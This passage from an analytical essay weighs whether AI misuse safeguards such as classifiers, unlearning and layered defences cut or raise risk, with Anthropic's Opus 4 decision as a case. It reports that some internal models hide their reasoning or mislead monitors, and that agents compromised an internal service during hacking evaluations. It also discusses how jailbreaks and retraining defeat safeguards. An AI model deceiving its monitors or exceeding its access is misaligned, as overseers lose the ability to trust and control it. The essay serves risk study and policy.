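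Higher stakes can't justify such a safeguard, because L multiplies the possible harm as well as the possible good. If ws is larger than qr, a greater danger is a stronger reason to leave the safeguard out. The cardiologists who prescribed encainide were right that their patients were at grave risk of sudden death, but that risk was not evidence that the drug would reduce it.

Safeguards that alter the model, such as steering and unlearning, can cause harm through side effects. A classifier leaves the model unchanged, so any harm it causes is more likely to come from how people behave once they trust it.

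The formula also assumes that the laboratory will release the model. In the original example, the safeguard reduces the expected loss from 10 to 8.5. If the laboratory could still withhold the model, release would be justified only if the model's benefits outweighed the remaining 8.5 plus the cost of the safeguard. A safeguard can therefore be well worth adding to a model that the laboratory should not release.

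### Reversibility and the value of learning

A laboratory can accept more risk with a safeguard it can remove. Suppose the figures in the original example apply to each month a model is in use, and the safeguard costs 2 a month. The expected benefit is 1.5, so the laboratory expects to lose 0.5 in the first month.

But suppose that after a month it finds out whether the safeguard works, and keeps it only if it does. There is a 30% chance that it works, in which case the laboratory gains 5 − 2 = 3 in each later month. Over six months, the expected total is:

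−0.5 + 0.3 × 5 × 3 = 4

If the laboratory could not remove the safeguard, it would expect to lose 0.5 in each of the six months, or 3 in total. The safeguard is worth applying only because the laboratory can learn more and reverse its decision.

A removable safeguard is no better than a permanent one if the laboratory never learns whether it works, and with an unmeasured safeguard it may well never learn. A company that switches on a classifier will quickly find out what it costs to run and how many harmless requests it blocks, but it is more likely to discover that the classifier has failed than to confirm that it works. Discovering failures is still useful. If the laboratory in the example could recognise half of all useless safeguards after a month, removed those and kept the rest, its expected total would be 0.5, slightly better than doing nothing.

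The laboratory also has to be willing to act on what it learns. After a trial found no benefit from stents, doctors soon went back to inserting them. A company may likewise hesitate to remove a useless safeguard if critics will accuse it of caring less about safety. Removing a safeguard also does not undo harm it has already done.

A company can easily reverse a classifier on its own servers by switching it off, loosening it or exempting particular users. A developer that applies unlearning to a model and then publishes the weights can't undo the release. If researchers show within days that the unlearning doesn't hold, the developer can release a corrected version, but the copies people have already downloaded will stay in circulation. The finding may still help the developer with its next model.

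Unlearning is hard to correct once the model's weights are published, so the developer should treat the release as permanent. If it keeps the weights private, it can go back to the earlier version at any time. If the unlearning also damaged the published model's knowledge of ordinary virology, honest users have to live with that damage or retrain the model themselves. The developer should also set r low, because the people most able to do harm may be able to reverse the unlearning.

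### How much does a second layer add?

A laboratory that doesn't trust any one safeguard can use several, so that an attacker has to get past them all. This is called defence in depth. If A and B are two layers, the chance that an attack gets past both is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

Suppose two layers of safeguards, A and B, each fail against 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, B fails against 10% of the attacks that get past A, so 1% of all attacks get past both. If the layers share a weakness, B may fail against every attack that gets past A. In that case, 10% of attacks still get past both, and B adds no protection.

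Two classifiers may well share a weakness if a developer trains them on the same examples. If those examples contain no requests in a rare language, both may miss a dangerous request in that language. A classifier and a customer identity check have less in common, so one attack is less likely to defeat both.

Testers can find out how far the failures overlap by trying the same attacks on each layer separately. Out of 1,000 attacks, each layer in the example should miss about 100. About ten attacks will get past both layers if the failures are independent, and about 100 will if they overlap completely. A laboratory that reports only that each layer stops 90% of attacks leaves out the most important number, which is how many get past both. Even the 1% rate for independent failures applies only to attacks like those in the test.

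Each further layer has less risk left to remove. If the expected loss is 10, a layer that stops 90% of the harm is worth 9. A second layer that is equally effective and fails independently reduces the remaining loss from 1 to 0.1, so it is worth 0.9. A second layer that fails whenever the first one does is worth nothing.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing severe risks. ASL-3 is meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

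Some of the protections make the model's weights harder to steal. Others guard against misuse. The most important of these are the Constitutional Classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. To back up the classifiers, Anthropic used slower, more thorough monitoring to look for jailbreaks after the fact, paid people to report them, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for them.

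Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the protections to Opus 4 although it had not determined whether the model needed them. It wanted them ready before a model definitely required them, and it expected to improve them through use. Anthropic added that it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold for requiring them.

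Anthropic was therefore unsure both whether the model was dangerous enough to need the protections and how well they would work. The evidence on the two questions was quite different.

### Did the model need the protections?

Anthropic ran several tests of how much Opus 4 could help with a biological weapon, usually with its safeguards removed. For most of them it had set thresholds:

| Test | Result for Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
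|---|---|---|
| Novices write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon | Scored 2.53 times as high as novices with only the internet | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, and 5 times or more is a significant added risk |
| First long virology task | 0.83 | Below 0.5 is reassuring, and above 0.8 points to ASL-3 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | Same as for the first task |
| Questions on bioweapons | Better than experts on 17 of 33 | More than 80% of the questions |
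| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | No design both evaded screening and could be assembled | A workable design that evades several screening methods |

The planning trial's result was below the threshold for concern, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. That was reasonable, because each group had only eight to ten people. Novices with internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. If the internet group's true average were 20%, the ratio would be about 3.2, which is above the threshold. Yet every participant's plan contained critical failures. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

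A written plan is only a proxy for a working weapon. A much larger trial, with funding from an industry body that Anthropic belongs to, tested whether language models help people in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

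The trial could have missed a real benefit from the language models. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language model group to succeed. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect on novices therefore looks unlikely, but a modest effect remains plausible.

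Language models seem to help more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to the models answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without. In the laboratory trial, participants often got wrong DNA sequences from the models, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Anthropic's planning trial probably overstated how much Opus 4 would have helped a novice build a weapon, though an attacker with laboratory training might have gained more.

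Looking back, Anthropic (2026) described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. The results of a laboratory trial were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

### Did the protections work?

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not base a risk estimate on solid real-world statistics. Anthropic aimed to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely attacks. Its main evidence that it had done so was that people had found earlier versions of its classifiers hard to break. Those versions guarded against chemical weapons. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic warned that they might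 be less robust. They blocked 99.7% of a large set of known attacks, but such a test reveals little about new ones.

A small trial came closer to measuring the safeguards' effect on people. Anthropic asked 24 novices, in three groups of eight, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another also had a model without safeguards, and the third had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied a jailbreak an expert had found. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did no better than the one with only the internet. The jailbreak apparently made the model's answers much less useful.

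This is better evidence than a refusal rate, because it compares what people achieved with and without the safeguards. But with eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that others reduce a model's abilities as much.

Anthropic forecast that an effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It assumed that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so frequent interruptions would be a serious obstacle. One day in ten is about 36 days a year. An attacker would keep losing access if those days were scattered, but would have more than a month of uninterrupted help if they were consecutive. Anthropic thought it could often fix a jailbreak within one to ten days, but that a more fundamental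 flaw might take weeks or months. It also recognised that an attacker who needed only a short session would be harder to stop.

The layers probably share some weaknesses. The classifiers that check requests and answers are language models trained in the same way, so a disguise that gets past one may get past the other. The rewards for reporting jailbreaks and the monitoring of black markets depend on people, so they are less likely to fail for the same reason. However, they work only after someone has found a jailbreak. They can interrupt a project that takes months, but they can't take back an answer that an attacker already has.

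All these safeguards also depend on keeping the weights private. Anthropic noted that a model with public weights might fail its tests against attackers, because people could probably remove the safeguards by retraining it. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard and no longer had to protect the weights from sophisticated insiders or from insiders working for a state. The company called this a minor revision. The change may have reflected what the controls could realistically do, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

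### Was the decision right?

Suppose Anthropic gave a 30% chance that Opus 4 could significantly help novices, and a 50% chance that the protections would stop most of them. If these are independent, there was only a 15% chance that the protections were both needed and effective. They would probably make no difference, like most smoke alarms, but they could still be worth having because the loss they prevented in the remaining cases might be enormous. Anthropic described the danger as improbable but severe in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), and admitted that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

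The other conditions were favourable. Anthropic later judged the burden of the protections to be reasonable. It could remove them, and it learned what to fix from attacks on them. The work also carried over to later, more capable models. Given that Anthropic was going to release Opus 4 anyway, adding the protections looks like a good decision, even if the model was harmless.

But Anthropic might not have released the model without the protections. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections whenever the company has not established that a model is far enough below the threshold. Without ASL-3, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or change the policy. The remaining risk therefore matters as much as the risk the protections removed. On the same guesses, there was also a 15% chance that the model was dangerous and the protections did not work. A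 catastrophe would have been much less likely, since someone would also have had to attempt an attack and succeed, but Anthropic had not measured how much less likely.

Withholding Opus 4 until the results of the laboratory trial appeared in February 2026 would have delayed its release by almost nine months, and Anthropic still would not have known whether the model needed the protections.

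## How can a weak safeguard increase the danger?

Anthropic's new protections probably made Claude Opus 4 somewhat safer, but they may also be the reason the public could use it in May 2025. A safeguard that does some good can still leave people in more danger because of what a company, a government or a user does after adopting it.

A safeguard sometimes gives false reassurance, meaning that people trust it more than the evidence justifies and act on that trust. Even people who judge a safeguard correctly may take more risk because they are better protected, which economists call risk compensation.

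### The extra exposure that cancels the benefit

In the earlier example, a safeguard with a 30% chance of halving the risk cut the expected loss from 10 to 8.5. Suppose the company then feels able to serve more customers, or to let the model do more without supervision, and that the expected loss grows in proportion to this exposure. If exposure rises by a fraction e, the gain disappears when:

8.5 × (1 + e) = 10, which gives e ≈ 0.18

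An 18% rise in exposure is enough to increase the danger despite the safeguard. A popular product may grow that much for ordinary commercial reasons, so the growth counts against the safeguard only if the safeguard caused it.

If a safeguard removes a fraction f of the expected loss, exposure has to rise by a fraction f/(1 − f) to cancel the gain. Exposure would have to double to cancel a safeguard that halves the loss, but a rise of about 5% is enough if the safeguard removes only 5%. A weak safeguard can therefore increase the danger if people become slightly less careful because of it.

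The better people think a safeguard works, the more they relax. A company that is certain the safeguard halves the risk will believe that the expected loss has fallen from 10 to 5. It could then double its use of the model, believing this would only bring the expected loss back to 10, when it would actually be 17.

Wider use also brings benefits, so a company may reasonably accept more expected harm to get them. But the company in this example doesn't know that it has accepted more expected harm.

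If a safeguard cuts the expected loss from releasing a model from 10 to 8.5, but the company would have withheld the model without it, the safeguard leads to a loss of 8.5 that would not otherwise have occurred. That loss has to be weighed against the benefits of the release. Outsiders seldom know whether the company would have withheld the model. If the chance of that is x, the expected loss without the safeguard is 10(1 − x), which equals 8.5 when x is 15%. If x is higher, adding the safeguard raises the expected harm. Similarly, if the loss of 10 builds up evenly over a year, postponing the release by eight weeks prevents about as much harm in that year as the safeguard does.

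Withholding a model removes only the risk from release, because the company's own staff may keep using it. An Anthropic spokesperson made this point in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Models may have even less protection inside the companies than they would in public. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, that companies have often not put safeguards in place for internal use.

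### Trammell's model of a company that responds rationally

The economist Philip Trammell has worked out how a well-informed company might respond to better safety. The company chooses a level of capability, C, meaning how powerful its AI system is or how widely it deploys it. Other people have already done an amount of safety work, S. The company values the result at:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which decreases with capability and increases with safety work. The second is what the company gets if there is no catastrophe, on a scale where a catastrophe is worth zero. The constant k is the value of a world without the AI system. If k is positive, the company would rather have no system than a catastrophe.

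More capability raises the second factor and lowers the first. The two effects balance when C + k = S, so the company chooses C = S − k, or no capability at all if S is smaller than k. With k set to 1, the results are:

| Safety work, S | Capability the company chooses, C | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the company triples capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 61% to 47%. If it had kept capability at 1, the chance would have risen to 78%. The company is better off by its own measure, expected value, which rises from about 1.2 to 1.9. People who gain little from the extra capability but would suffer in a catastrophe are worse off.

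This company judges the risk correctly. If it didn't, the result could be much worse. For example, if S is really 2 but the company believes it is 4, it will choose a capability of 3, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe will be only 22%.

The pattern occurs only if the company prefers having no AI system to a catastrophe and is holding capability well below the level it would choose if safety were no concern. The second condition fails if, for instance, the company can use a capability of at most 3. Raising S from 4 to 8 will then leave its choice unchanged and raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 47% to 69%. Aviation may have followed the pattern only at first. Nobody would fly regularly in an aircraft as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first ones, so early improvements led to more flights and more crashes. Once people were flying about as much as they wanted, further improvements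 mostly saved lives.

Critics of the model doubt that the second condition holds in AI. If companies are already going as fast as they can, safety work cannot make them go faster, so it is simply good. They also point out that much safety research, such as testing for dangerous abilities, shows people how large the risk is, which may restrain the company that would otherwise underestimate it most. And some of the disagreement between companies and safety researchers is probably about facts, whereas in the basic model the company has perfect knowledge and differs only in its preferences.

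Trammell does not claim that the effect is large in AI, and guessed that companies were showing little restraint while systems were still fairly weak, but would show more once systems became both very valuable and very dangerous. That prediction now looks more plausible. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. If safety concerns are what prevent the release of those models, a new safeguard could lead the companies to release them.

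### Drivers, seat belts and racing cars

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from driving. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that American law had begun to require in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without it. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, largely because drivers responded by taking more risks. Some of the data suggested that fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were.

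Later studies often found much less compensation, or none. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav examined American seat belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. But two studies of NASCAR, the American stock car series, found strong evidence that drivers took more risks as their cars became safer.

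The difference fits Trammell's conditions. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, while an ordinary driver who speeds saves only a few minutes. Some compensation surely happens on ordinary roads too, since people would drive more carefully if a spike on the steering wheel pointed at their chest. But this compensation is hard to measure, partly because drivers may take years to notice that cars have become safer. On balance, the evidence suggests that compensation usually cancels only part of a safety measure's benefit.

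Two differences between AI companies and ordinary drivers suggest that the companies would compensate more for a safeguard by taking extra risks, though nobody has measured this. First, the companies are in a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Second, a reckless driver risks their own life, whereas most of the people whom a misused model might harm have no connection with the company.

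### Safeguards as the basis for release

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because safeguards stop people from using the dangerous abilities it has. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how quickly the leading companies moved from the first argument to the second. Until spring 2025, they said their models could not help much with biological weapons. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might.

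Overestimating a safeguard becomes more serious when a company relies on it to justify releasing a model. If the model can't help anyone build a weapon, a useless classifier in front of it does no harm beyond its cost. But if the model can help, and the company releases it because of the classifier, overestimating the classifier means overestimating how safe the model is.

Some companies supported the new argument better than others. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their classifiers were robust, though not a complete argument that their models were safe. Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI claimed that its model refused nearly all harmful requests, yet the model answered direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin. xAI may have deliberately aimed its safeguards at a narrower set of requests. These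 judgements are more than a year old, but FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 found a similar gap between the companies.

### Confidence that outruns the evidence

Companies explain how they will manage severe risks in public documents called safety frameworks. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined versions of five frameworks published up to March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI is likely to end in disaster, published the essay, but the three writers speak only for themselves.

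Collman and colleagues object that none of the frameworks states how much risk would remain after all the safeguards, or how much the company would accept. They also show that the wording hides uncertainty. For example, Google DeepMind describes measures for models that "pose risks of severe harm", but it can only mean models it has judged to pose such risks. The plan therefore doesn't cover a dangerous model that passes the tests by mistake. They want companies to publish estimates of the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has thought of, as they say NASA does for the chance of catastrophic failure.

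One objection is that such an estimate would be mostly guesswork, and there is a real danger that an official-looking figure might reassure people more than an admission of ignorance. But a company that releases a model has already judged the remaining risk acceptable, and outsiders can criticise a published guess more easily than an unstated one. The essay is less convincing on jailbreaks. Its claim that protections tend to collapse within minutes or days of a model's release is no longer true of the best-defended models, although experts can still break them.

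A company can also pass off improvements in general ability as improvements in safety, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call "safetywashing" in their paper *Safetywashing*. To find out how easily this could happen, they combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on a safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

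Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers have used to measure alignment, had a 78.7% correlation with general capability. The correlation for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was 62.1%. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench tracked general capability about as well as a capability test would. A company could train a bigger model, get a higher alignment score, and announce progress on safety without having worked on safety.

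A safeguard may still be useful when its benchmark correlates highly with general capability, and Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good. The two tests also measure helpfulness more than danger. AISI found that jailbreak resistance depends little on general capability, so the recent gains are difficult to dismiss as safetywashing.

A record without disasters may reassure people even more than test scores. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that each generation of AI systems released without a catastrophe makes it harder to call for stricter standards for the next. But such a record is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare. If each of ten models had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, there would still be about a 90% chance that none of them did.

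Regulators and users mostly depend on what the developer tells them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, warns that accepting a manufacturer's claim that failure is unlikely gives a false sense of control. A user who believes that an AI agent can resist malicious instructions may give it access to their email and bank account. If that belief is wrong, an attacker can do far more damage than if the user had been suspicious. Cases in which a safeguard persuaded a government to relax its oversight are harder to find, and this part of the argument is still mostly speculation.

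*Representation Engineering* (2023), an influential paper on steering, describes in an appendix one way its own research might increase danger. People may worry less about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, which could encourage companies or countries to race harder.

### Better measures and warning signs

A weak safeguard may take the place of a stronger one. Suppose a team of engineers could spend three months either on a classifier that lowers the expected loss by 1.5 or on protection against theft of the model's weights that lowers it by 4. Building the classifier makes the world safer, but leaves the expected loss 2.5 higher than if they had protected the weights. Similarly, the use of transplants to treat breast cancer kept patients out of the trials that would have tested the treatment.

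Stein-Perlman thinks companies risk making this mistake. On this view, misuse of a company's own service is a fairly small problem that companies largely know how to solve, while stolen weights and models with harmful aims of their own are larger problems on which they have made less progress. Classifiers may still attract effort because they give a company an impressive figure to publish when it releases a model, such as the share of attacks blocked.

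However, safeguards don't always compete for the same people. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from teams that build and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. In that case, the extra safety work left fewer people to work on capability.

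Other safeguards remove the warning signs that would have led a company to do more. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, and reviewers catch ten of those cases. The developer then trains the model to avoid the behaviour they reported. Afterwards it misbehaves in 12 of every 1,000 tasks, all in ways that the reviewers miss. The reported rate has fallen to zero, although the true rate has fallen by only 40%. If the developer responds by giving the model twice as many tasks, it will misbehave in 24 of them, and the reviewers will catch none of these cases. This seems to be a practical concern, because people familiar with the most advanced internal models told Mills that some of these models hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version of it for the monitors.

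In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that even a safeguard that works may be harmful. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would improve her grip and let her climb higher before she fell, so a friend who wants to protect her should refuse to give her any. Likewise, if a serious AI failure is certain to happen eventually, safeguards that postpone it until systems are more powerful make it worse.

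The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the safeguard is certain to fail. Cappelen and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that fallible people write, install and enforce every safeguard. They also consider the reply that some safeguards, like a net, limit the damage from a fall instead of preventing it. A sandbox partly works this way.

The comparison is also weak because a climber who breaks her leg at a low height stops climbing, while a company may carry on after an early AI failure. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations two days after finding that agents had compromised an internal service. An early failure would protect people from a later and worse one only if it made companies stop or change course, so without safeguards both might happen. The argument is more persuasive about safeguards that hide small problems, because a company can learn from small problems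 without anyone being badly hurt.

### Would the companies release anyway?

This holds only if people would behave more cautiously without the safeguard. If a company would release the model anyway, x is zero, and even a weak safeguard reduces the expected loss from 10 to 8.5. The company should apply it if the cost is low enough, and critics who talk the company out of it make people less safe.

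xAI's conduct in 2025 fits this account. It released Grok 4 in July, and only in August announced that the model might have dangerous abilities and needed safeguards against them. The release evidently did not wait for the announcement. The two models that FAR.AI found easiest to break a year later were also on sale. For a company that sells a powerful model with weak protection, a slightly better classifier is probably a plain improvement.

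In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends a version of this argument for the whole industry. Amodei believes that halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A careful leading company can publish its safeguards and put pressure on others to match them. If that is right, an imperfect safeguard may do good in models that other companies would have released without it.

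Careful companies might be the only ones to adopt costly safeguards, and they might then fall behind careless competitors. So far this has not obviously happened. The two companies whose models resisted FAR.AI's attacks best, Anthropic and OpenAI, are also among the leaders in capability.

A company can misuse the claim that others would release their models anyway. Stein-Perlman quotes passages from the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as they stood in 2025, that left room for the companies to weaken their safeguards if a competitor did not adopt similar ones. The reasoning is that one more poorly protected model adds little danger once another is available. OpenAI said in its policy that it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

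GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains why the danger may still grow. A company can't easily tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to them. And if every company measures itself against the others, several may lower their standards at once after one does, or standards may slip so gradually that nobody objects.

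### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. As Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

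Separately, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted that delay.

Anthropic's release pause counts strongly against the idea that companies always release models even when their safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic has the best public evidence for its classifiers, and it still held models back because the classifiers weren't good enough. It did this despite having deleted a commitment to plan for pauses from its framework, which Collman and colleagues had criticised it for.

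The pause also shows that Trammell's second condition holds at Anthropic, at least for now. The company is restraining itself and has said which safeguard will end the restraint. Once it decides that the classifiers are good enough, people will gain access to more capable models. That may be a good exchange if the classifiers have really improved, but if they have only improved on the tests, the safeguard will increase the danger. Anthropic's record gives some reason for caution, since the company narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet that standard for Opus 4.

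Sceptics have asked how much the announcement cost Anthropic. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, though one day's price is poor evidence of what a delay costs over a year. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the training delay was safetywashing, since a company that had just finished one stage of training might have been about to use its computers for something else anyway. Another replied that an insider might expose the claim if it were false. Outsiders can check the release pause more easily than the training delay, because they can see whether new models appear.

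### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

The most useful evidence would be a record of what a company planned to do if a safeguard failed its tests, written before it knew the results. If the plan was to release on the same date with a warning, the safeguard was not the reason for release. If the plan was to wait, the safeguard's true effect has to justify all the remaining risk. Companies probably have documents that show what they planned for past models. Anthropic has begun giving evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture the kind of access to its models that employees have, and outsiders with similar access to release decisions could read those documents.

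Even without such records, delays and failures can show whether a company relies on a safeguard. If the safeguard is late, a company that depends on it will postpone the launch, while others will go ahead. If someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats the safeguard, a company that based its release on it should restrict the model until it has a fix. A company that leaves the model on sale unchanged either would have released it without the safeguard or is ignoring its own argument for release.

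Researchers could look for risk compensation by comparing the number of users, the permissions that agents receive and the length of time that agents work unsupervised before and after a company adopts a safeguard. But these measures of exposure are all rising for other reasons, so a simple comparison would be misleading. A company could get a cleaner answer by introducing the safeguard in some randomly chosen teams or customer accounts first, telling them about it, and checking whether they give their agents more freedom than the others do. If they gave them 5% more, a safeguard that removes 15% of the expected loss would still be well worth having, but if they gave them 30% more, the expected loss would rise despite the safeguard.

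## What evidence should a safeguard need, and how can it be gathered?

A company that holds a model back until its classifiers are good enough has to decide what "good enough" means and how it will know. Most of the rules that companies and governments have written about this require some evidence that safeguards work, but let the company decide how much and what kind.

### What companies and laws now require

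OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one of the more detailed company rules. For all the safeguards it selects against severe harm, OpenAI promises to identify "methods to measure their efficacy and an efficacy threshold". Staff report the results, their assessment of the remaining risk, and any weaknesses in the evidence. An internal committee then recommends deployment, further testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can do so without the committee.

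Taken literally, this would stop OpenAI from relying on an unmeasured safeguard, because nobody can check one against a threshold. But in an appendix, OpenAI lists unlearning, data filtering and steering among the safeguards that could support a claim that users cannot get dangerous help. The tests listed beside them are red-teaming, jailbreak bounties and benchmarks, and counts of jailbreaks found in past use. These tests measure how well the whole system resists jailbreaks, so they can't show how much of that resistance comes from unlearning. OpenAI presents the list as illustrative and acknowledges that many of the techniques need more research. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

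The industry's own guidance is looser. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) advises developers to verify that safeguards "effectively reduce risks to acceptable levels under realistic conditions". It describes testing safeguards separately and together, giving testers at least as much access as real attackers would have, and tracking safeguards after release, because attackers find new ways round them. The guidance is voluntary, and it leaves each company to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

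A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and it then has to give regulators a framework for managing risk. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian rules, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". Recording these conditions is useful because it lets others test the justification. If a company's argument depends on a jailbreak taking an expert several days, the company should write that down, and anyone who finds a jailbreak in an hour has then refuted the argument.

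California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives developers a reason to make few promises and keep them vague, since vague promises are hard to break.

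OpenAI promises a measurement, the European rules require a reasoned justification, and California mainly requires companies to publish promises and keep them. None of the three specifies what figure a safeguard must reach or how strong an attack it must survive.

### How the companies scored

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

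Scores on safeguard evidence were among the weaker ones. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable threshold, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate, that its safeguards against misuse must meet. None scored above 25% for showing that those safeguards met whatever threshold it had set. Only OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored as high as 25% for having outsiders check them, and both left the checking optional. For models under its ASL-3 protections, a promising clause required Anthropic to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk.

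The ratings apply to documents, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. Scoring also involved judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. More seriously, a company could improve its score without improving its evidence. If it promised a jailbreak success rate below 1%, it could meet that threshold by testing against old attacks. A useful threshold must also specify the attacker, for example "no universal jailbreak after 100 hours of work by five experts who have not seen the system before".

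### Deploying a safeguard without counting it

Under most of these rules, a company either has evidence for a safeguard or should not rely on it. A better rule would separate the decision to use a safeguard from the decision to rely on it. Just as it makes sense to fit a cheap smoke alarm before anyone has tested it, a company could deploy a safeguard without proof that it works, provided the safeguard is cheap enough and unlikely to do harm. But the company could not count the safeguard in a safety case until it had evidence.

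*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

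Suppose a laboratory will release a model only if its safety case puts the expected loss at 8 or less. Without safeguards, the loss is 10. Good tests show that a classifier removes 10% of it. The laboratory also has a steering vector that it guesses would remove 20% of what is left, but it has no reliable test of that. If it counts both, it gets:

10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2

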